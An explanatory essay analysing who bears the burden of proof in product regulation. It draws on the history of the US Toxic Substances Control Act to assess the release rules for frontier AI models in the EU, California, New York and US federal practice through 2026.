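# Who should bear the burden of proving a new AI model is safe

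## What is a burden of proof, and how did the 1976 chemicals law assign it?

A burden of proof is a legal rule about who must establish a disputed fact, and who loses if nobody does. Every trial uses such rules, and so does the regulation of new products. Legislators must decide who has to find out whether a drug, a pesticide or a solvent is dangerous, and what happens to the product until that is known. Those who want rules for releasing new artificial intelligence (AI) models face the same decisions.

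The United States made that choice for industrial chemicals in 1976, when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) and put the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge of it. Congress placed most of the burden of proof on the EPA, heard complaints about the results for decades, and rewrote central parts of the Act in 2016. The Act therefore provides half a century of evidence about how such a choice works in practice.

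### Four rules inside one phrase

Lawyers have used "burden of proof" to mean more than one thing, and the difference can decide a case, as it did in the US Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko had mined coal for 31 years and claimed compensation for black lung disease. A judge at the Department of Labor found the evidence on each side equally convincing and decided for the miner under a departmental policy called the "true doubt" rule. The Supreme Court rejected that policy. The general statute on how federal agencies decide cases puts the burden of proof on whoever asks for an order, and the Court read this to mean that the person asking, here Ondecko, loses when the evidence is equally convincing on both sides.

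The Court called this risk of losing when the evidence is evenly balanced the burden of persuasion, and distinguished it from the burden of production, the duty to present evidence in the first place. Describing product regulation requires two more terms. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker may act on it. The default is what happens to the product if nobody proves anything or the regulator does nothing. The default hardly needs a name in a trial, because the judge has to rule for one side, but an agency can leave a case undecided.

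A hypothetical example shows that the four are independent. A company wants to sell a floor sealant whose vapour might scar the lungs. Under the starting rules, the agency gathers the evidence, loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and must show that harm is more likely than not, and the sealant goes on sale after 90 days unless the agency objects. The agency cannot afford the rat study that would settle the matter. Its only evidence is that one related compound is harmful and another is harmless, which puts the chance of harm at about even. This does not meet the standard of proof, so the sealant goes on sale.

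If the company has to produce the evidence and nothing else changes, it pays for the study, the study finds scarring in rats, and the agency can now meet its burden of persuasion. If only the burden of persuasion moves to the company and the study is never done, the odds are still even, so the company loses and cannot sell the sealant. If the agency keeps both burdens but the standard drops from "more likely than not" to "reasonable suspicion", even odds are more than enough for the agency to block the sale.

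The default determines what happens if the agency makes no decision. Suppose its only reviewer is on leave and the 90 days run out with the file unopened. Nobody has weighed any evidence, so the burdens and the standard don't apply. Under the starting rules, the sealant goes on sale on day 91, but if the default were reversed, it would stay off the market.

A politician who promises to "put the burden of proof on industry" could mean any of these changes, and some are harsher than others. Moving the burden of production does not even favour one side in advance. If the rats had stayed healthy, the company would have had a stronger case than before.

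### Sell unless stopped, or wait until cleared

Two families of product law differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under a notification regime, a maker tells the regulator what it intends to sell and may go ahead unless the regulator stops it. Under an approval regime, the maker must wait until the regulator clears the product. A slow regulator harms the people exposed to the product under notification, but under approval it harms the company and the customers who would have benefited.

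American drug law is the standard example of an approval regime. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024) defines such a regime as one that requires experiments before marketing and lets a regulator veto a product based on the results. A drug company tests a molecule on animals, then on people in successive phases, and submits a very large dossier to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses it to decide whether to approve the drug. The FDA usually sets a higher bar than the company would set for itself, which gives the company a reason to run more experiments. Pesticide law is similar. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, points out that producers of both drugs and pesticides must give the government information demonstrating that their products are safe, at least for the intended use.

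In its 1997 history of TSCA, *The Toxic Substances Control Act*, the EPA called the drug law a registration statute and TSCA "a weaker notification statute".

Approval and testing usually go together, but a law can require one without the other. As Carpenter notes, many governments require a fee or a form, but no experiment, before a product may enter the market. A legislature could also make companies run tests but let the product go on sale if the regulator has not read the results in time. Policymakers in Washington considered several of these combinations before 1976.

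### Why Congress passed the Act

At the start of the 1970s, the federal government could regulate a few classes of chemicals, such as drugs, food additives and pesticides, before they were sold. For the rest, it had air and water laws, which applied only once a substance had escaped into the air or water. *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026), whose authors work at a law firm that advises chemical companies, describes TSCA, the 1976 law, as an attempt to control chemicals before they became pollutants. The idea came from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body. Its 1971 report found that most testing covered only immediate poisoning and that knowledge of slow effects, such as genetic mutation, was inadequate. The council objected to allowing "the entire population or the entire environment to be used as a laboratory".

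Its first draft of a bill, from December 1970, would have put the burden of production on the makers of new chemicals, who would have had to meet the EPA's test standards before selling. The Commerce Department objected, and President Nixon had the requirement removed before the bill reached Congress. Senator William Spong of Virginia then proposed an amendment that would have restored it and also required companies to get the EPA's authorization before starting production, which would have reversed the default as well. The historian Angela Creager recounts the objections to the amendment in *To Test or Not to Test* (2021). C. Boyd Shaffer, for the chemical manufacturers' association, told senators that animal tests could delay a product by three to four years and cost $200,000, and that excessive testing rules would end innovation by smaller firms. Russell Train, who chaired the White House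 council, warned of the load that premarket clearance would place on the EPA. Shaffer was arguing mainly about the burden of production, and Train mainly about the default.

The Senate passed a version with premarket authorization in 1972, and the House passed one without it. The two chambers could not agree then or in the next Congress. The revelation in 1975 that Kepone, an insecticide, had poisoned dozens of workers at a Virginia factory drew national television coverage and broke the deadlock. Industry negotiators now wanted a bill they could accept. They said afterwards that they had agreed to advance notice of new chemicals in exchange for lighter reporting duties. President Ford signed the bill on October 11, 1976.

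### What the parts of the Act did

Four sections of the US Congress' *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) matter most here. Section 8 required the EPA to compile an inventory of every chemical that companies were making or processing in the country. Any chemical not on the list counted as new, and section 5 required its maker to send the EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before starting production. Section 4 allowed the EPA to make companies test a chemical, whether new or old. Section 6 allowed it to restrict or ban a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", a phrase Congress never defined. The table shows where each section fits in the four-way scheme.

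| Part of the Act | Who produces evidence | Who loses if it is inconclusive | How strong it must be | If the EPA does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory (section 8) | Makers report identities, amounts, uses and data that already exist | Nobody, since listing involves no judgment on risk | No standard | The chemical stays on sale |
| Notice for a new chemical (section 5) | The maker hands over what it has | The EPA | For a temporary limit: too little information, plus either a risk that "may" be unreasonable or large-scale exposure | Production may begin |
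| Testing (section 4) | Makers, but only once the EPA has issued a rule | The EPA | A risk that "may" be unreasonable, or large quantities with exposure; also a gap in the data that only testing can fill | No test takes place |
| Restriction (section 6) | Mostly the EPA | The EPA | A "reasonable basis to conclude" that the chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk | No restriction |

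The right-hand column shows why TSCA was a notification law. If the EPA did not act within the 90 days, the company could start production. The EPA then added the chemical to its inventory, which already listed about 62,000 substances that had been on the market before reviews began. The EPA did not have to explain why it had not acted on an ordinary new chemical. Congress required published reasons only in narrower cases, such as a new use that the EPA had already singled out, and even then the company could begin without waiting for them.

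Congress had declared a different policy at the start of the Act, writing that developing adequate data "should be the responsibility of those who manufacture and those who process" chemicals. This seems to place a burden of production on industry, but the policy did not bind companies by itself. The EPA had to make the findings for a test rule before it could require companies to develop data, and a company filing a notice had to submit only the data it already had or could reasonably find. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that for existing chemicals the EPA generally had to do the costly, slow work of obtaining data.

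Under one rule in Section 5, a lack of information could count against the maker, but only if the EPA acted. If the agency had too little information to evaluate a new chemical, and the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or would reach many people, it could propose an order to limit or prohibit the chemical until data arrived. It had to do so at least 45 days before the notice period ended. If the company then filed specific objections, the order did not take effect, and the EPA had to either concede that the objections were right or ask a federal court for an injunction.

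A few provisions of the Act reversed these burdens. A company that wanted to test-market a new chemical without the usual notice had to satisfy the EPA that doing so would not present any unreasonable risk. The EPA could also list suspect chemicals, and anyone filing a notice for a new chemical on the list had to include data that they believed showed it to be safe enough. The sharpest reversal concerned polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial chemicals already notorious by 1976. Congress itself banned their manufacture, starting two years after the Act took effect. Anyone who wanted an exemption had to petition the EPA, and the ban still applied to them if the agency did not act. The EPA could grant an exemption, for a year at most, only if it found that no unreasonable risk would result and that the petitioner had tried in good faith to develop a substitute.

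### Risk tiers and frontier models

PCBs were, in effect, their own risk tier. A risk tier is a class of products that carry the same duties because their expected danger is similar. The FDA uses tiers for medical devices and requires premarket approval for Class III, the most innovative and risky devices. The European Union's 2006 chemicals law, known as REACH, sorts substances by quantity. Bergeson and Engler explain that, regardless of exposure, a company must register a substance once it makes or imports one metric ton a year, and must provide more data and a chemical safety report once it reaches ten tons. Tonnage is a crude proxy for danger, but a company can measure it without first determining how dangerous the substance is.

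For AI, the usual candidate for the top tier is the frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Carpenter uses a definition that Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023: "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit dangerous capabilities". A foundation model is one trained broadly enough that others can adapt it to many tasks. The two definitions would work differently as legal triggers. A developer can measure capability, at least roughly, but under the second definition someone also has to assess the possible danger before anyone knows which duties apply. The models in the top tier also keep changing. In January 2024, Carpenter gave GPT-4 as an example and warned that the frontier might move past it within months or a few years, which it has.

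### How far the comparison with chemicals holds

Chemicals are a fair comparison for AI models for three reasons. First, the maker knows most about the product. A chemical company knows its planned output, intended uses and test results, and an AI developer knows what went into training and what its internal tests found. Second, harm can appear late. Builders used asbestos widely for fireproofing and insulation before its effects were known, and users may discover a dangerous ability in an AI model long after its release. Third, new products keep arriving. GAO counted more than 700 new chemicals entering commerce in an average year.

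Whether AI models arrive in comparable numbers depends on what counts as a product. Few organizations can afford to train a frontier model from scratch, and Carpenter argues that approval is more feasible where producers are few, so a regulator of frontier models might have an easier task than the EPA had. But anyone who holds a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can train it further. Low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added numbers, makes this cheap. If every adapted version needs its own review, the regulator will have less time for each and will miss dangerous ones. If none does, a developer can get a harmless model cleared and someone else can make it harmful a week later. Carpenter also raises the prospect of models that generate new models, in which case the number of products would no longer depend on how many people are making them.

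Chemical regulators have had less trouble deciding what counts as new, because Congress could define a substance by its "particular molecular identity" and a company could check whether its molecule was on the inventory. AI models have no equivalent of a molecular identity. The nearest tool in TSCA is the "significant new use" rule, which the EPA could issue to require a fresh notice for a certain new use of a known chemical. A similar rule could cover a model that someone retrains or connects to new tools, but under TSCA the duty to give notice did not exist until the EPA wrote the rule.

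If a model turns out to be unsafe, a developer that runs it only on its own computers can withdraw it faster than any company could recover a solvent from the soil. Once the weights are public, people can easily copy them, so recall and repurchase, two of TSCA's remedies, no longer work. A default of "sell unless stopped" is therefore much riskier for a model with public weights than for a hosted one.

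AI models can also act as agents, choosing their own steps towards a goal someone has set and carrying them out with tools such as a web browser. The possible harms therefore depend on what people ask a model to do and which accounts and machines it can reach. Drug reviewers mostly know which harms to look for. After a century of pharmacology, they can list the ways a molecule may damage a liver and estimate the probability of each. Carpenter doubts that regulators of frontier AI can assume any such list, since some harms may be ones nobody has yet imagined. This is a particular problem for the standard of proof, because regulators can apply a test such as "more likely than not" only after someone has named the harm.

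## Who has to prove what before an AI model is released today?

Lawmakers writing rules for frontier models have no agreed list of harms to work from. Most have named a few extreme ones, such as help with biological weapons, and left developers to identify the rest. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have such rules in force. New York's take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has enacted a similar law. In the EU, California and New York, developers must produce substantial documentation and send some of it to officials, but they can release a model without waiting for a reply. The US federal government has no statute on frontier models, but in June and July 2026 it kept one model off the general market until officials agreed to its release.

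| Regime | What the developer must provide | When | Who receives it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Technical documentation with test results; a public summary of training data | Ready by release | The EU's AI Office, on request; the public | Release proceeds |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Notice that the model has crossed the threshold; from signatories of the Code of Practice, also a safety framework and a report on each model | Notice within two weeks; report normally by release | The AI Office | Release proceeds |
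| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model; summaries of risks from internal use | Report by the day of release; summaries usually every three months | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | Release proceeds |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports | As in California | The public; a new state office | Release proceeds |
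| Federal order of June 2026 | Nothing compulsory; a developer may offer access to the model | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | National security and other agencies | Release proceeds |
| Federal practice with GPT-5.6 | Access to the model and answers to officials' questions | Before general release | The Commerce Department and senior officials | Release waited |
| Federal accord of September 2026 | An internal safety team, an outside auditor, control standards | By the end of December 2026 or January 2027 | A committee of the company's own board | Release proceeds |

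### The European Union's two tiers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "general-purpose AI models", roughly what others call foundation models. Its duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while older models have longer to comply. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Every developer must keep technical documentation that includes its testing methods and results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models. It must also provide information about the model to companies that build on it, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the duties to keep documentation and inform other companies, unless their model belongs to the Act's upper tier.

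This lower tier imposes little more than a burden of production. The developer must have the test results, but the documentation rule doesn't set a score the model must reach, and the AI Office may never ask to see the results.

The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs there once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which the developer can count. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs well ahead, the notice can arrive before the model is finished. Unlike a premanufacture notice for a chemical, it does not start a waiting period.

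A developer can argue that its model, though above the threshold, is not dangerous enough for the upper tier. The Act puts the burden of persuasion on the developer. If its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the upper tier. The only consequence is that the developer must meet the stricter duties, and it may still sell the model.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines also partly address the problem of adapted models. Someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This spares the many small users of low-rank adaptation, but it also means that a modification that removes a model's safeguards and uses little computing power will usually trigger no filing.

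The Act requires developers of upper-tier models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to secure the models against theft. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter first writes a framework for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It then reports on each model, justifying in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and stating the conditions under which that justification would fail. Every signatory has to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Independent evaluators also have to test the model in most cases.

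Of the written rules now in force on either side of the Atlantic, this one comes closest to making a developer argue that its model is safe, but its timing weakens it. The AI Office need only have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit a shorter interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later, so the public can have the model for three weeks before any official has the full argument for releasing it.

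Signatories also promise to go ahead only if they themselves find the risks acceptable, by criteria they wrote. If the AI Office disagrees, it has to start proceedings. The Commission can run its own evaluation of the model and can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. So the developer produces the evidence, but the Commission bears the burden of persuasion when it imposes a fine.

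The Act requires a developer that hasn't signed the Code to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. On a plain reading, if it is unclear whether a developer's own methods are good enough, the developer has not met this requirement. It has to show that it has complied with its duties to test and to reduce risk, which is less than showing that the model is safe.

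### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and imposes heavier duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce that risk, how they protect the model's weights and how they use outside evaluators.

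The Act counts an incident as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A model that gave thousands of people slightly bad medical advice would be outside the definition, however much harm it did in total.

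A large developer must publish a report on its website by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, and the report must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. No agency receives the report in advance or is required to read it. The state's Office of Emergency Services separately receives summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation over a missing report, a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the published framework. The state then has to prove its case, as in other civil suits.

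*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind the law's design. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by generating evidence. It leaves companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and it lets government bodies check their claims. This is a defence of moving only the burden of production, at least for now. It depends on the checking, and Ziosi concedes that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

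New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which is close to the phrase Congress left undefined in the chemicals law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

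Dropping the ban had a limited effect on the burden of proof. Under the ban, the state would still have had to persuade a court that a given risk was unreasonable, and a developer could still have released its model without asking anyone's permission. But the ban would have let the state take legal action over a model's danger alone. Under the amended Act, as in California, the state's case must be based on what the developer published, reported or failed to do.

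Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the Californian and New York Acts as state laws on frontier AI. Ziosi describes it as a similar framework inspired by SB 53. To the extent that it follows SB 53, it too relies on disclosure and leaves the release decision to the developer. California may go further than SB 53. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the state unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Neither proposal is law yet.

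### Publishing a framework is not showing that a model is safe

Laws like SB 53 require a company to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a document describing its procedures. They don't require the company to prove that its models are safe, though people often describe them that way. A company can follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model, because the framework was poor or the tests missed something.

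Suppose a large developer wants to release a model on Friday. On Monday, it gets inconclusive results from tests of whether the model would help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen. Some testers did better with the model than without it, but there were too few testers to tell whether that was chance.

In California, whether the developer can legally release the model on Friday depends largely on the framework it wrote months earlier. If the framework promises to withhold any model that the tests have not cleared, a Friday release breaks that promise, and the Attorney General can sue. If it promises to withhold a model only when the tests show substantial help, the developer may publish a summary calling the results inconclusive and release on schedule. In effect, the company sets its own standard of proof and decides who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. A cautious company that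 made the stricter promise also runs a greater legal risk than a careless one that made the looser promise, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less. Publication offsets this to some degree, since customers, journalists and legislators can compare the frameworks.

Under the EU's Code, the same developer would also have to explain in writing why the risk is acceptable despite an inconclusive result. The AI Office could challenge a weak explanation, but people would already be using the model by then.

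Under drug law, a comparable result could keep the product off the market while the company ran a larger trial. Under such a duty to show safety, the developer bears the burdens of both production and persuasion, and the default is to wait. No rule in the EU, California or New York combines these elements for AI models.

### What the June order asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and sets up an entirely voluntary scheme. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the steps. Federal agencies had 60 days to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is capable enough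 to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer may give federal evaluators access to it for up to 30 days.

The order allows up to 30 days for evaluation before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners". Many accounts described this as a 30-day review before public launch, but sharing with partners is a separate step that often comes shortly before a launch. The order does not keep a model off the market if the evaluators have not finished, and as the law firm WilmerHale noted, developers still control whether they take part and when they release.

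On paper, the order is weaker than the 1976 chemicals law, which made notice compulsory. A developer that takes part gives the government access to test the model, rather than submitting its own evidence. The evaluators decide only whether the model is covered, so nobody bears a burden of persuasion and release is the default. The order's tests concern cyberattacks, so a model that was dangerous only because it could teach people about pathogens would not clearly be covered.

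### How GPT-5.6 came to wait

Within ten days, the administration went well beyond its order. On June 12 it issued an export control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the directive cited national security and applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a review of the security concerns.

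That order applied to models customers already had, but the next case was premarket review. In late June, officials asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reported that regulators considered the model functionally equivalent to Anthropic's restricted ones and were approving access customer by customer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company would comply but did not want this as a long-term arrangement. OpenAI argued publicly that withholding the strongest tools from people who defend computer systems leaves those systems more exposed. The argument has some force where the same ability can help both attackers and defenders find flaws.

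The review went through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. According to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026), the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director were also involved. The article reports that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and that Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks. GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9, about two weeks after news of the request. Stan calls it the first American frontier model to reach the public through a federal review.

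At least one release has waited for clearance. In the four-way scheme, OpenAI supplied much of the evidence, and the default was no public release until officials approved it. The burden of persuasion in practice lay with OpenAI, since unresolved doubt prolonged the restriction. The standard of proof is unclear. At the launch, OpenAI said the models were more capable than their predecessors in biology and cybersecurity but did not reach the "critical" level in its own safety framework (Xinhua, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family*, 2026). The officials were evidently looking for something other than that threshold, or wanted to check it for themselves.

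OpenAI could legally have declined the request, but it probably didn't feel free to. The Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic's models offline at short notice, and they were still offline when the request to OpenAI became public. Refusing might have led to an export ban. The request also had little to do with the procedure in the June order, whose framework was not yet finished.

### A licence whose terms are secret

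The agencies met their August 1 deadline for the testing framework, but the White House declined to disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials invited the leading companies to a meeting where they could review a draft, but according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), the administration had published nothing on how developers would submit models, how it would test them or what might happen if a model did badly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished in September.

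By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. It said that outsiders did not know which models the system covered, who had access to the framework, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could matter in the EU, because the US government might object to a developer giving the AI Office a model, even if the developer owes the office evidence about it.

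Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. That description is accurate for GPT-5.6. How far it holds for the models released since is harder to establish, because the document that might settle the question is secret. Hashim and colleagues and Conner both wrote months after the GPT-5.6 review and treat the practice as continuing, which is some evidence that it is. But one well-documented case and two informed descriptions are limited evidence that every new frontier model now needs permission.

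A formal licence would also differ from current practice in ways that affect the burden of proof. Licensing laws generally tell applicants what to submit and what they must prove, often set a deadline for the decision, and usually let refused applicants appeal to a court. A developer dealing with the administration may have learned some of this in private, but the public has not, and it cannot judge whether officials released GPT-5.6 because they had good evidence that it was safe or because OpenAI had negotiated well. Keeping the government's cyber tests secret is defensible, because developers could train their models to pass published tests, and attackers would learn which abilities worry officials most. Those reasons do not justify secrecy about procedural rules, such as how long a review may last and whether a developer who hears nothing may release the model.

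### The September accord and the December deadlines

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate accord with the White House. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord contained four commitments but no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadlines came on December 3, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

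These are still voluntary promises about how a company organizes itself. The auditor is the most interesting part, because an outsider with real access could produce evidence that the company would rather not have looked for. But much depends on terms that the commitments leave open. They set no deadline for the auditors' work, and the company being audited chooses and presumably pays the auditors. The company also sets the standards that the board committee will check, as it does under California's law, but that law lets the Attorney General sue a company that departs from its published framework.

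None of the December commitments ties an audit to a release. A company could hire its auditor on December 31, launch a new model in January and receive the auditor's first findings in the spring without missing a deadline. If those findings were bad, the accord's published terms would not oblige the company to withdraw the model. As in June, the government would have to rely on an export order or a request that the company thinks it unwise to refuse.

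## What happens to products already on the market when the rules begin?

When a rule on releasing products takes effect, customers are already using products that no official has examined. Lawmakers can grandfather those products, which means exempting them from the review that newer products must pass. The exemption can be permanent, or it can last until a deadline or until something about the product changes. The 1976 chemicals law grandfathered existing chemicals very generously, and nearly thirty years later about three-quarters of the chemicals on the EPA's list were still there because of that exemption.

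### How 62,000 chemicals skipped the review

A chemical counted as new if it was not on the EPA's inventory, regardless of how dangerous it was. Companies had to file a notice before they started producing a new chemical, so the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in commerce when reviews began in 1979 never had to pass one. GAO reported that the inventory held more than 82,000 chemicals by 2005. By then, the EPA had reviewed over 40,000 proposed new chemicals, and companies had gone on to make about half of them.

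The exemption applied to a substance regardless of who made it, so a firm that had never made a listed solvent could start without filing a notice. An established maker could also multiply its output or sell the solvent for a new purpose without filing one, unless the EPA had issued a significant new use rule covering the change.

Leaving the old chemicals alone made some practical sense. Bergeson and Engler count a little over 700 EPA decisions on new-chemical notices a year before 2016. At that pace, reviewing the 62,000 existing chemicals would have taken almost 90 years, even if the agency reviewed nothing new. But Congress did not tell the EPA to start with the worst ones, and did not require it to review existing chemicals until 2016. The EPA spent the late 1970s setting up the inventory, the notice system and the reporting rules. By 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the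 62,000.

People came to treat a place on the list as a sign of approval. Bergeson and Engler blame this misperception for letting manufacturers develop processes and complicated supply chains around chemicals that the EPA had never reviewed. Because the EPA had to weigh the economic cost of a restriction before imposing one, it needed more evidence of harm as more businesses came to depend on an unreviewed chemical over time.

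The exemption also favoured old products over new ones. Suppose a factory uses a listed degreaser and a chemist invents a substitute that is probably safer. The chemist has to file a notice, wait 90 days and perhaps accept limits or pay for tests, while the maker of the old degreaser has to do nothing. If neither product has good data, the chemist can't show that the substitute is an improvement.

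This bias is stronger when the rules for new products are stricter. Before 2016, the EPA restricted about 24% of new chemicals, so review did little more than delay most of them. Since then it has restricted 85% in some way, and Bergeson and Engler report that companies file far fewer notices and prefer to launch in the European Union. They call this preference paradoxical because EU law requires more testing up front. A possible explanation is that the EU also requires data on old chemicals, so new ones compete with products that have had to meet similar requirements.

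### Elk River: an emergency without data

In early January 2014, a chemical called 4-methylcyclohexane methanol leaked into the Elk River in West Virginia and contaminated the drinking water of hundreds of thousands of people. Liebler's *Better Safe Than Sorry* recounts that state officials could not find any meaningful safety data on it. An official in that position has to tell people when they can drink the water again. A laboratory can measure how much of the chemical is in the water, but the measurement is of little use to an official who does not know what dose is harmful. Animal studies can determine the harmful dose, but they may take years.

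Congressional hearings on the spill led to calls for changes to TSCA's testing and reporting sections. Liebler goes further and argues that manufacturers should have to prove their chemicals safe. The spill better supports the more modest demand that somebody produce basic data before an accident. Ending the exemption for old chemicals would not have been enough, because new chemicals could also get through the EPA's 90-day review without any toxicity tests.

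### Can a forty-year-old process be new?

The significant new use rule let the EPA bring a known chemical back for review, and a 2024 court case tested the rule's limits. Inhance Technologies, a Texas company, had used the same process since 1983 to treat plastic containers with fluorine, which forms a barrier that stops dangerous contents from leaking out. The EPA began investigating after PFAS turned up in an insecticide stored in one of the containers. PFAS are a large family of long-lasting chemicals that research has linked to cancer and other diseases. The agency confirmed that Inhance's process was creating them.

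By then the EPA had a rule that seemed to apply. In 2015 it had proposed to treat making or processing certain PFAS as a significant new use unless the use was already going on. Companies could protect an ongoing use by reporting it before the EPA finalized the rule in 2020. Inhance reported nothing. Neither the company nor the EPA knew until March 2022 that the process made PFAS, and the EPA's list of industries the rule might affect did not include fluorination. In December 2023 the agency found that three of the PFAS presented an unreasonable risk and that six more might, and it ordered Inhance to stop making all nine. Inhance said the order would bankrupt it.

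Judge Cory Wilson (2024), writing for the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit in *Inhance Technologies, L.L.C. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, threw out the orders. The case depended on the meaning of "new", which Congress had not defined. Inhance said a new use is one that did not exist before, while the EPA said it is one the agency did not previously know about, and each could cite a dictionary in support.

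The court sided with Inhance, mainly because of the Act's structure. Section 5 requires notice "before" manufacturing and requires the EPA to consider factors such as "projected" volume, which makes sense only for something that has not started. Section 6 covers all chemicals but requires the EPA to weigh costs and benefits first. If the EPA could use section 5 whenever it discovered an old process, it could avoid that weighing. The court also thought the EPA's reading raised a constitutional fair-notice problem, since Inhance would have needed "extraordinary intuition" to know in time that the rule applied to it.

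Because the process was old, the EPA could not use its quicker power to stop production of three chemicals it had found to present an unreasonable risk. The court did not decide whether the evidence supported the agency's findings on risk. Goldberg Segalla's *Fifth Circuit Tells EPA 40-Year-Old Fluorination Process Isn't New* notes that the EPA could still act under section 6, as even Inhance conceded. That meant starting again under a more demanding procedure.

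The decision also changed who bears the consequences when a use goes unreported. *What's New?*, by Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that worked on Inhance's side, explains that under the EPA's approach, industry bore much of the burden of making sure the agency knew about ongoing uses. After the ruling, an unreported use can keep its protection, at least in some cases. This is fair to a company that could not have known about the use. But the court's main argument, about the structure of the Act, does not depend on what the company knew, so it would also protect a company that had deliberately avoided finding out.

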